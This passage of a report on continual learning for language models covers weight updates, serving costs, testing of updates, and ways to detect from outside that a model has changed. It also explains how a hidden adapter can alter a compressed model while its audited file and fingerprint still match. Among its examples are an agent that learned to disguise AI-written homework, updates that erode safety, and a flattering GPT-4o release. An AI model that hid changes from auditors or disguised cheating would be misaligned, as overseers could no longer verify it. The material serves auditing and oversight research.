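Weight updates were clearly faster only when the three users shared a model. With separate models, which is what personalisation usually means, they took as long as saving notes, and for the student they were slower than Mem0 (19.2 sessions against 13.4). Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences were related, so training for one user helped the others. Real users' preferences may be less compatible, and sharing weights means one person's corrections change the answers other people get. The preferences were also easy to write down, since a sentence such as "don't use bold text or numbered lists" covers much of what the student wanted. Unlike weight updates, though, notes take up space in every later prompt.

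### Learning from finished work

When programmers rewrite a coding assistant's suggestions, their corrections show more about what they wanted than a rejection does. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) use these corrections to train the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, a Tencent product. When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats the code now between those two passages as the right answer. A second model trims that code to a suitable length, and a filter removes faulty code and passwords.

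At Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people used CodeBuddy each day, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, a relative increase of 39%. The share of all code that came from the AI rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of only about 9%. Programmers therefore probably saw fewer or shorter suggestions than before, as happened with Cursor Tab.

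Echo is strong evidence that a company can improve a product by training on its use, since thousands of people used the results at work. It is weaker evidence for tailoring a model to one organisation. Everyone got the same model, and when Tencent gave it to outside customers, acceptance rose there too, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so much of what it learned from Tencent's programmers was evidently useful to programmers in general. The improvement over the five months also doesn't show a model learning by itself, because it came largely from engineers refining how they processed the data, and the main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples.

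In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a Microsoft team (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried to train small models without the corrections. The models played two text games without being given the rules. After each batch of games, the model wrote down what it had learned, such as which squares to avoid. The trainer then adjusted the weights until the model behaved the same way without the notes as it had with them.

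In Frozen Lake, where a player crosses a small grid without falling into holes, Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its notes in the prompt and 31.1% after training. In the other game, a box-pushing puzzle, a larger model improved from 7.5% to 18.2% with notes and 21.4% after training. In both games, training the model from its notes worked better than putting them in the prompt. Training directly on records of the games instead of notes left the puzzle score almost unchanged at 7.8%. But a single round of training used at least 1,280 recorded games. Few people would repeat one task that often, so this method suits a company's combined traffic better than a single user's.

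### New weights behind an unchanged file

*In-Cell Learning* adds new knowledge to a compressed model without changing the model's published file. Compression to 4 bits stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared with neighbouring weights, so many slightly different weights get the same code. If the nearest available values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. Training can move a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, and compressing it again gives the same code.

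The method is an adapter with a limit on how far it can push each weight:

$$W' = \hat W + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA).$$

Here $\hat W$ is the weight in the published file, $M$ is the distance from $\hat W$ to the nearer edge of the rounding gap, $s$ is a fixed multiplier, and $\odot$ denotes weight-by-weight multiplication. Since tanh lies between -1 and 1, no weight can leave its gap, however long the training runs. At rank 64, the two thin matrices hold 69.7 million numbers for a model with 1.7 billion weights, about 5% of the weights they adjust. For a 27-billion-weight model, the update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB, compared with about 12 GB for the published file.

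The researchers wrote real facts into published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, which could then recall 83% to 99% of them. Compressing the updated weights again reproduced the published codes in all but two runs. In each of those two, one weight out of 1.4 billion had moved outside the range of values that compress to its published code.

Someone who checks only the published file can therefore conclude that a model is unchanged when it isn't. Suppose a hospital approves a compressed model and records the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. The operator later adds a small update that teaches the model a wrong drug dose. The fingerprint still matches because the approved file hasn't changed. Even if an inspector rounds the weights in use, the result will match the file, because the method guarantees it. To detect the change, the inspector would need to find the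 separate update, examine the weights in use before rounding, or test the model's answers.

The inspector must check the shared scales as well as the codes, because doubling every scale would double every weight without changing the codes.

The researchers state that their check certifies nothing about content or behaviour, and that an auditor should test the served model again. They argue that covert use would be easy to catch, because an update holding a whole collection of facts lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by about seven points. That may not hold for an update designed to avoid detection. In another experiment, they trained updates not to affect how the model handles unrelated text. The model then recalled 86% of the new facts, while its error on unrelated passages rose only from 28.5 to 29.2. An update holding just a few false facts could well have an even smaller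 effect.

### What a model forgets

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. For example, a model with two weights might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained only on a new fact, that the input (1, 0) should give 3, the first weight rises to 3. The model now gives the right answer for the new input but answers 4 for the old one. Training on both facts together would have produced weights of 3 and -1, which give the correct result for both inputs. The standard remedy, called rehearsal, is to repeat old material alongside the new.

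In-Cell Learning reports that a model taught facts in successive batches retained 19.3% of what it had originally learned from the first batch after training on five more. Rehearsal, which repeats samples of the earlier batches, raised that to 84.8%. A model trained on all 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them, about twice as many as the model that learned them in sequence with rehearsal.

Rehearsal didn't prevent all losses in a run of six batches on an 8-billion-weight model. Recall of each new batch fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the last, and the HellaSwag score ended 13.7 points lower, with more than half of that drop coming with the first batch. The gaps also fill up, and the researchers estimate that the smaller model could absorb only two to three times as much as its first batch before the operator has to compress it again, which produces a new file with a new fingerprint.

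Training on the model's own answers causes less forgetting than training on someone else's. The Microsoft team tested its game-playing model on IFEval, a benchmark unrelated to the games. The score stayed close to its starting point when the model trained on its own answers, but fell when it trained on answers written with the notes in view. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B three compatible style preferences one after another, using 500 exchanges for each, and it kept the earlier ones. However, three style preferences are much less to retain than thousands of facts.

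Rehearsal is awkward for personal models because the company must keep some of a customer's old material to repeat it. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days can repeat general text, but not chats older than that.

Further training can also erode safety behaviour, as it did in experiments by Bakman and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their own method can't tell a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model into breaking its rules. Their main tests measure helpfulness, instruction-following and knowledge, so stable scores don't show whether the model's refusals have changed. In OpenClaw-RL, an agent came close to this problem when it learned to disguise AI-written homework because its user, a student, wanted that.

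Personal weights would also require much more safety testing. A provider that ran 1,000 safety questions on each of one million adapters would have to check a billion answers, and do it again after every update.

### Whether weight updates are needed

Several people in the field doubt that models need to learn this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks they do, but he explains the opposing view in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so a model that could keep six months of work in its context window could learn the job without any change to its weights.

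Some models accept about 2 million tokens, which is about 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, for each of the 125 or so working days in six months. That would hold an employee's emails and notes, but probably not every document, meeting and piece of code as well. Good summaries would let a model cover more, and context windows have grown quickly. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims, more modestly, that models would transform the economy even if they never learned continually.

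Dzhulgakov said simulated training has the advantage of comparing many attempts at the same task. Patel replies that this works well for programming, but that nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. The information a model would need for such work appears only in real use, once, and often months after the decision that mattered. He also thinks an ever-growing record of text is a poor substitute for learning, because compressing experience helps people generalise.

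Patel doubts that skill on short tasks will carry over to long ones. His evidence is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may do worse if it is served with a longer context than it was trained on. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

The 2026 experiments support the sceptics on preferences, since written notes or a written profile worked as well as new weights for a single user. For facts, the answer depends on how many tokens each method uses. In-Cell Learning's models answered 82% to 90% of questions about obscure subjects using 75 tokens per question, while systems that looked up documents used 90 to 827. When the researchers split the documents into fragments, as many real systems do, the lookup systems answered 41% to 74%. With whole documents, the best of them scored higher than the models with new weights.

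Patel's argument is mainly about skills, for which the evidence is limited. The In-Cell researchers taught models the documentation of new Python libraries, and the models got better at choosing the right parameter names. An early draft also claimed that the models could write working programs with the libraries, but the researchers withdrew that claim because they had never run such programs.

Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, gave the publication Transformer a stricter standard: a system should gather its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it is solving, and learn the answer without overwriting earlier knowledge. None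 of the experiments described here meets that standard. Microsoft's models came closest, by writing their own lessons, but researchers chose the games and decided when to train. In-Cell Learning depends on an operator to supply the facts and recompress the model when it runs out of room.

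## What it costs to keep updating a large model in service

After training, the company must copy the new weights to every machine that answers users. An adapter for one customer is a small file, but updating the shared model can mean moving a terabyte, pausing servers, discarding cached work and testing the result. Most published measurements of these costs come from reinforcement learning, in which a training cluster sends new weights every few minutes to servers that generate practice answers. They are also relevant to products since, according to Cassano on Sequoia Capital's podcast, Cursor's live loop uses the same technology to deliver weights.

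### Copying a terabyte

A model with 1.04 trillion weights, like the one behind Composer 2, takes up 1.04 terabytes at one byte per weight. That is 8.32 trillion bits, so one copy takes about 83 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

A five-hour cycle like Composer's produces 4.8 updates a day. Suppose a company runs 100 replicas across four regions, and each replica is a group of machines holding one full copy of the model. If every update leaves the training cluster over a single link, the cost depends on how many copies the link carries and whether the company sends the whole model or only the 2% that changed.

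| What the link carries | Whole model, per update | Whole model, per day | 2% differences, per update | 2% differences, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 83 seconds | 5 TB | 1.7 seconds | 0.1 TB |
| One copy for each of 4 regions | 5.5 minutes | 20 TB | 6.6 seconds | 0.4 TB |
| One copy for each of 100 replicas | 2.3 hours | 499 TB | 2.7 minutes | 9.9 TB |

Sending 100 full copies would occupy the link for nearly half of each five-hour cycle. Sending one copy per region and letting the replicas pass it on takes only 5.5 minutes. Training leaves much less time for copying. Dzhulgakov says a training step for Composer took 5 to 15 minutes, so copying the whole model to four regions could take longer than the step.

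Links between regions can be far slower than this. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that moving a trillion-weight model of about 2.2 terabytes between two Amazon data-centre regions took 87.5 minutes, with each machine's connection limited to at most 5 gigabits a second.

Within one data centre, sending updated weights to the serving machines takes seconds. Older software gathers all the weights on one machine and broadcasts them, which took about 50 seconds for a one-terabyte version of Kimi K2, according to LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026). In *fabric-lib* (2025), 256 training processors each send their part of the model directly to whichever of 128 serving processors need it, and the update takes 1.3 seconds. The vLLM project, which develops serving software, reports 7.53 seconds for Kimi K2 at two bytes per weight (2026).

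More replicas can still slow such a system down, because each may fetch the same part from the same source. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) found in *WeightBridge* that with 16 replicas, one such direct method took 34 times as long as their own, in which the replicas also exchange parts with each other. Their work at Meta was motivated by a production workload whose processors had spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weights.

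### Sending only the differences

Sending 2% of the model is enough because rounding leaves most stored weights unchanged. Servers often store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has only 128 possible values between one power of two and the next. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives the example of a typical weight of about 0.019, whose stored value changes only if training moves it by more than about 0.00007. A step of reinforcement learning typically moves it by about 0.000003, so it can take about 25 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up.

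Jiang, Li and colleagues found that 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values in six open models changed per training step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that more than 98% stayed the same even between versions eight steps apart. In Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, the file of differences between versions averages 20.3 GiB for a model of 1,024 GiB. Dzhulgakov estimates that Composer's file is about 20 times smaller than the full model, which would be 50 GB, while the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives "a handful of gigabytes". The size probably varies with the training step, the number format and the compression, but sending weights between continents is practical at any of these sizes.

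One way to record a difference is XOR, an operation that produces a mask marking which bits changed. If a stored value ends in the bits 01 and the new one ends in 10, the mask ends in 11, and applying it to the old value flips both bits. Most masks are all zeros, which compress to almost nothing. But applying a mask twice restores the old value, so a server that crashes halfway through an update can't safely start again with the same masks. Jiang, Li and colleagues avoid this by sending the complete new values on a second attempt. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes a system that turns the masks into complete values before changing the processors' memory.

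A difference file also works only with the version it was computed from. New or restarted servers need a full copy first, so companies publish one from time to time. That explains why Fireworks AI reports sending 94% less data over 50 updates, rather than 98% less. Two full copies and 48 difference files would come to about 3,000 GiB, compared with 51,200 GiB for 50 full copies. The sender also needs extra memory to keep the previous weights for comparison.

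Measured update times are short. Fireworks and Cursor usually delivered an update to distant clusters in under a minute. Jiang, Li and colleagues needed 150 to 300 seconds for a trillion-weight model, even when they made 3% or 5% of its values change. Baseten reports an average of 36 seconds from publishing an update of the model GLM-5.3 to the first answer from the new weights. But Baseten and Fireworks both sell this service, and Baseten's test update changed only 0.09% of values, about a tenth of what Jiang, Li and colleagues usually saw.

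Two released checkpoints may also differ more than two consecutive training steps do. Cassano says Cursor's live loop has to take "very large steps". A company on a five-hour cycle could send the whole model if the differences became too large to be worth sending separately.

### Swapping weights on a running server

Before a server can use new weights, they have to be in its format, which is often quantized. Quantizing a table of weights usually requires having the whole table in one place, which conflicts with sending it in pieces. WeightBridge doesn't yet support this step, though fabric-lib quantizes the weights from 16 to 8 bits during the transfer. Quantization can also turn a small change into a large one. If many weights share a scale factor and training changes only that factor, many of the served values change.

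The fast systems overwrite the old weights in place to avoid needing double the memory. Fireworks AI's *Weight sync* describes servers that monitor a shared storage folder and load new weights from it without restarting. The server does most of the work in the background while the old version keeps answering, then stops taking requests while it writes the changes. This pause lasts about 30 seconds in Cursor's system and 6 seconds in Baseten's. At Fireworks, a request that arrives during the swap gets an error, and the customer's program must retry it.

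A 30-second pause 4.8 times a day takes a replica out of service for 2.4 minutes, or 0.17% of the time. If replicas update in turn, users may not notice the pauses. But during the changeover, two people asking the same question may get answers from different weights, and one person's consecutive messages may go to replicas running different versions. Jiang, Li and colleagues prevent this by holding all requests until every server has confirmed the new version. That suits training, but in a product it would interrupt service for all users at once.

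### Cached work that no longer fits

To answer a message, a model needs numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in the conversation. Servers cache these numbers so that they don't have to recompute them for each message. If a programmer adds 2,000 tokens to a coding session that already has 100,000, the server processes 2,000 tokens with the cache and 102,000 without it, or 51 times as many.

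The server computes the cached keys and values by multiplying inputs by the model's weights, so changing the weights makes the cache wrong. If a weight of 0.5 turned an input of 2 into a key of 1.0, and an update raises the weight to 0.6, the key should now be 1.2. A server that kept the old cache would combine keys and values from the old weights with calculations from the new ones. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models, describes clearing the cache at every weight update for this reason.

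Users wait longer for a reply after the cache is cleared. In fabric-lib's tests on a model with 235 billion weights, the first token of an answer took 0.2 seconds to appear for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and 16.7 seconds for one of about 128,000. Someone in a long session when an update arrives could wait similarly long for the next reply, and the servers would be busiest just after the update because many long sessions would need recomputing at once.

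Fireworks also has a setting to let sessions that began before the swap keep using their old cached values. The user avoids the wait, but the next reply mixes old keys and values with new weights, so neither checkpoint alone would have produced exactly that reply. Anyone trying to reproduce it later would need both versions and the time of the swap.

### When training and serving disagree

Another problem with training on live use is that the trainer and the server can calculate different results from the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers and trainers add numbers in different orders, and a large model does billions of additions.

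Rounding errors normally have little effect on the quality of answers. But the trainer needs the probability the model assigned to each token when the server generated it. If the server gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.45 with the same weights, the trainer treats the rounding error as a change in the model's behaviour.

Composer's design makes the problem worse. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Dzhulgakov gives the example of a layer that picks the 8 highest-scoring of 384 experts. A tiny difference in the scores can swap one expert for another, and training would then adjust an expert that wasn't used to produce the answer. Cursor's server records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones, except for some whose scores look implausible. Cursor also found that a fast,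 approximate form of division in its 4-bit calculations made training break down after roughly a hundred steps.

Dzhulgakov says that fixing the order of every addition could make the system two or three times slower, but that a slowdown of a few percent is enough to remove about 90% of the mismatch. The fix also needs maintenance, because a change to the serving software or hardware can bring the mismatch back.

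### Many adapters on one model

Adapters avoid most of the copying. If each adapter were the size of In-Cell Learning's update for a model with 27 billion weights, files for 1,000 customers would take up 100 to 400 GB, compared with 12 TB for 1,000 full models. Adapters also add little computation, since a rank-16 adapter increases the multiplications for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by less than 1%. A server can process many customers' requests together through the shared matrix and add each customer's adjustment separately.

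Updating one customer's adapter invalidates only that customer's cache. But customers whose adapters change the keys and values can't share cached work, even for identical text. The adapters in use must also fit in the processors' memory, and a customer whose adapter is stored elsewhere must wait for it to load.

Changing the shared model takes the most work, because each adapter was trained to correct a particular set of weights. If an adapter adds 0.1 to a weight of 1.0, and an update moves the shared weight to 1.2, the total becomes 1.3 instead of 1.1. The provider would have to check every adapter again and probably retrain some. With 1,000 adapters and a new shared model every five hours, it would have 4,800 combinations to check each day. A provider with many adapters therefore has a strong reason to leave the shared model unchanged for months.

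### Being able to go back

OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025. Copying the weights can take much less time if the old checkpoint is at hand. Updating a model every five hours produces about 34 checkpoints a week. Full copies of all of them would take up 35 TB, but one full copy and 33 difference files would take up only about 1.7 TB. If the difference files are XOR masks, a server could step back through the versions one at a time, because applying a mask again undoes it.

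Frequent updates make a bad version harder to find. OpenAI took about three days to judge the flattering version of GPT-4o unacceptable. A system that updated every five hours would have released about 14 more checkpoints in that time, each trained partly on users' reactions to a faulty one. Rolling back would discard any improvements in those checkpoints, and every long session would lose its cache again.

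### Testing every update

Cursor's five hours include automated tests. To test a checkpoint during training, Cursor reserves a group of serving machines, copies the weights to them and runs a fixed version of its product there. The tests therefore cover the model as users would receive it, including its compression and the software around it. Using more machines shortens the tests. For example, 200 machines running one task at a time would finish 1,000 ten-minute tasks in 50 minutes.

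Small drops in quality are much harder to catch quickly. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench. On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance would typically move such a score by about 1.5 points between runs. Cursor reduces this variation by averaging several passes over the tasks, which takes more computing time. If the average can reveal a drop of one point and each update makes the model 0.2 points worse, comparing each update with the previous one would not reveal the decline, but after a week the model would be nearly seven points worse. A developer therefore has to compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with the last one.

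False alarms also create work. If a company runs 20 tests on each checkpoint, and each test wrongly fails 1% of good checkpoints, about 18% of good checkpoints fail at least one test. At 4.8 checkpoints a day, engineers would investigate a false alarm almost every day and would be under pressure to loosen the thresholds.

Detecting rare harms takes much larger tests. If 1,000 safety questions produce no bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers with no bad ones, all judged correctly. Automated judges can grade that many answers within hours, but people probing the model for unexpected faults can't.

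Tests on users are the slowest. Meta and Kuaishou both ran their A/B tests for a week, as long as 34 of Composer's cycles. Extra machines don't shorten these tests, because their purpose is to see how people behave over several days. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open imitation of Cursor's Tab training, suggests letting volunteers use the model while it learns from them, and releasing it to everyone else only if an A/B test shows that people accept its suggestions more often. The model could then keep updating quickly for volunteers, while most people would get new versions later. RLinf had too few users to try this, so its experiment used an AI judge instead.

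Developers could also repeat their full tests only for large updates, but it is hard to say how large an update must be to need them. Jackson and colleagues don't say how far test scores would have to fall to hold back a Composer update, and they don't mention safety tests. OpenAI based its testing on the kind of release, which is probably why it didn't send the GPT-4o update to outside testers.

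A developer could compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the last fully tested version, using a measure such as RADE's $D$, and stop the loop for a full test when the total drift passes a preset limit. This would be a better trigger than the share of weights that changed, which is easy to calculate from the difference file but is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Bakman and colleagues built models that lost their safe behaviour after a single harmless-looking update, and rounding makes the stored change look even smaller.

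### What sets the pace now

The argument that engineering still holds companies back is strongest for training, where new weights arrive every few minutes and a stalled cluster is very expensive. It is also strong for companies with slow links, many adapters or serving software that doesn't match their trainer. It is weak for a product updated every five hours, because sending one copy of Composer's weights over a fast link takes less than 1% of that time, and swapping them in takes even less.

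Cursor hasn't published how the five hours divide between steps, but part of the time must go to waiting for users to respond. Faster networks or better tests wouldn't shorten that wait. A product with fewer users would need longer to collect the same amount of feedback.

How much testing slows updates depends on how much testing the developer requires. Cursor showed that a company can release several checkpoints a day if it accepts automated tests as enough. That is easier to defend for a programming tool, whose output users can run and check, than for a chatbot that people ask about their health. A company that wanted a week-long user test before each release could update only about once a week unless it ran tests in parallel, however quickly it could copy the weights.

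Customers who build their own software on a model have to test as well. If a firm needs one day to check that its prompts still work, a model updated every five hours will change about five times during the check. Such a firm would reasonably pay for a pinned snapshot instead, even if the frequently updated version were better on average.

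## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Most customers can't see a model's weights, so to check for a change they have to send the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Comparing them word for word doesn't work, because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers vary even when it hasn't changed. The customer has to test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

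Suppose a model answers yes to a question 60 times out of 100 in March and 66 times in June. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 7 points, so a gap of 6 is no evidence of a change. If the June count were 80, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about twice in a thousand. This probability is called the p-value. A small p-value is evidence of a change, but a large one doesn't rule out a change too small to detect with that many answers.

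### From benchmarks to probabilities

In an early comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that those versions were explicitly different, so the study couldn't reveal an unannounced change to a version that was supposed to stay the same.

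Critics also objected that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing any ability. Suppose a test asks whether certain numbers are prime, and all of them are. A model that always says yes scores 100%. If an update makes it always say no, it scores 0%, although neither version can recognise a prime. The drop in score is good evidence that the model changed, but not that it got worse.

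Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Testers need far fewer requests to detect a change with logprobs, which give token probabilities directly, than with answers, which show only the token that came up. If the probability of a token rises from 12.2% to 13.5%, a tester who sees only the answers needs roughly 10,000 of them on each date to notice. The same rise moves the logprob from -2.10 to -2.00, which a handful of requests can reveal.

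Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs that come back, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the server processes each request alongside others and may use different hardware. The researchers therefore average each token's logprob over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ on the first date, $\bar b_i$ is the average on the second, and there are $n$ tokens, the size of the change is

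$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

Suppose the averages for three tokens are -0.20, -2.10 and -3.00 on the first date and -0.22, -2.00 and -3.06 on the second. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06, so $S$ is 0.06.

A permutation test checks whether an $S$ of 0.06 is larger than ordinary variation between replies would produce. With ten replies from each date, the tester mixes all 20, deals them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates $S$, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the dates don't matter, so the real $S$ should look like the shuffled ones. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed. If 400 do, ordinary variation could explain the difference.

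### How small a change the logprobs reveal

To compare tests, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained some versions further on real conversations for 1 to 512 steps, and damaged others by deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured how well each test separated altered models from originals using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

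| Test | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter, for one token back | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares whole answers | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's models. The AUCs of the top two tests have overlapping margins of error, so the advantage in overall accuracy is uncertain. The difference in cost is clear, and so is logprob tracking's advantage in detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected a change when the researchers had deleted about one weight in 1,000. The algebra questions did so only when one in 16 had been deleted, and model equality testing only when half had been.

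All three tests had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA adapters. One step of adapter training moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary training. After 256 steps, the adapter had moved them about as far as ordinary training did in one step.

How hard a change is to detect depends on the size of the update as well as its type. Chauvin and colleagues trained at a very low learning rate. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a rate 100 times higher for their adapters in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, and their method detected the change within the first pass through 500 examples. A company training an adapter for a customer wants a noticeable effect, so its adapters would probably be closer to Zhu's than to Chauvin's.

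### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months in 2025 and identified 37 suspected changes.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
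| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, mostly served by companies that host other developers' models. A host has no obvious reason to retrain weights that anyone can download, so new serving software or a more compressed copy of the model is a likelier cause. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

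Among companies serving their own models, the only suspected change was to xAI's Grok 4, between July and October 2025. OpenAI's endpoints showed no change, which fits its policy on dated snapshots. They included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, tested between June and December. But zero changes in 6.9 combined years is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 changes a year per endpoint. The results also cover only the API, not the models in ChatGPT.

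The live monitoring was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. An hourly test with the usual 5% threshold would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. To avoid these, the researchers compared each 24-hour window with the next and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A small monthly update could easily fall below this threshold.

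### Questions with two tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned logprobs. The rest give a tester only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for logprobs by using border inputs, prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied.

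The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token. If the top two are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and repeated requests give a mixture of both. After a small change to the weights, one of the two usually becomes slightly more likely, and the model picks it every time.

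To see why this is so sensitive, suppose the model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by $g$. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of the higher-scoring one is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/\tau})$. How easily a tester can detect a small change in $g$ depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, whose square is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

If the scores are tied, $p$ is always 0.5, so this quantity keeps growing as the temperature falls, from 0.25 at temperature 1 to 25 at 0.1 and 2,500 at 0.01. If the scores differ by 1, it falls from about 0.2 at temperature 1 to 0.005 at 0.1 and practically zero at 0.01, because the model almost always picks the higher-scoring token. The paper proves a general version of this result for language models.

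Ties are easy to find. The researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. They then send each border input 50 times to record its usual mix of answers. In each later check, they send five border inputs three times each. Even if the model hasn't changed, an input with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five inputs would do so in only about one check in 1,000.

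On altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs separated the altered models from the originals with an AUC of 0.87 even after a single step of ordinary training.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. This shows the method is widely usable, but they didn't monitor all of those endpoints for changes. In an earlier, separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

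One of the eight changes has a documented cause. According to its public changelog, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Customers who kept requesting the old name therefore received answers from different weights, though nobody had retrained the old model. Two more changes, to a DeepSeek model on other hosts, may have had a similar cause.

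### Comparing a provider with a trusted copy

Other tests compare a suspect service with a trusted reference. Their developers mostly want to catch relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and might secretly substitute cheaper ones. The same tests can compare a service with how it behaved earlier.

Zhu and colleagues' method is for open-weight models, because the tester must run a copy. For each of 100 ordinary questions, the tester gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the copy, then ranks the 101 answers by how unlikely the copy was to produce their words. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so about ten of the provider's 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the rankings. If 30 fall in the most unlikely tenth, something differs between the provider's system and the copy.

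The method worked well on models with hidden instructions to ignore their safety rules, and less well on models compressed to 4 bits. It mostly missed 8-bit compression. Its questions look like normal traffic, so a provider can't easily recognise them.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model has been substituted for another by asking questions about obscure facts that the original model answers consistently, even if wrongly. GPT-5.4, for instance, gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Other models often answer such questions differently. The test caught all 155 model substitutions that might be profitable for a relay, with no false alarms in 16 controls. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on real relay platforms.

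The researchers then repeated the questions to see how long the answers stayed the same. All 16 models still matched their original answers after seven weeks. By the ninth week, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was answering 7.8% of questions differently, up from 1.7%, and the researchers saw the same shift on the official API. In September 2026, about six months after the start, 10 of 11 retested endpoints still matched. The exception was GLM-5, served by its developer Z.AI, where the share of changed answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

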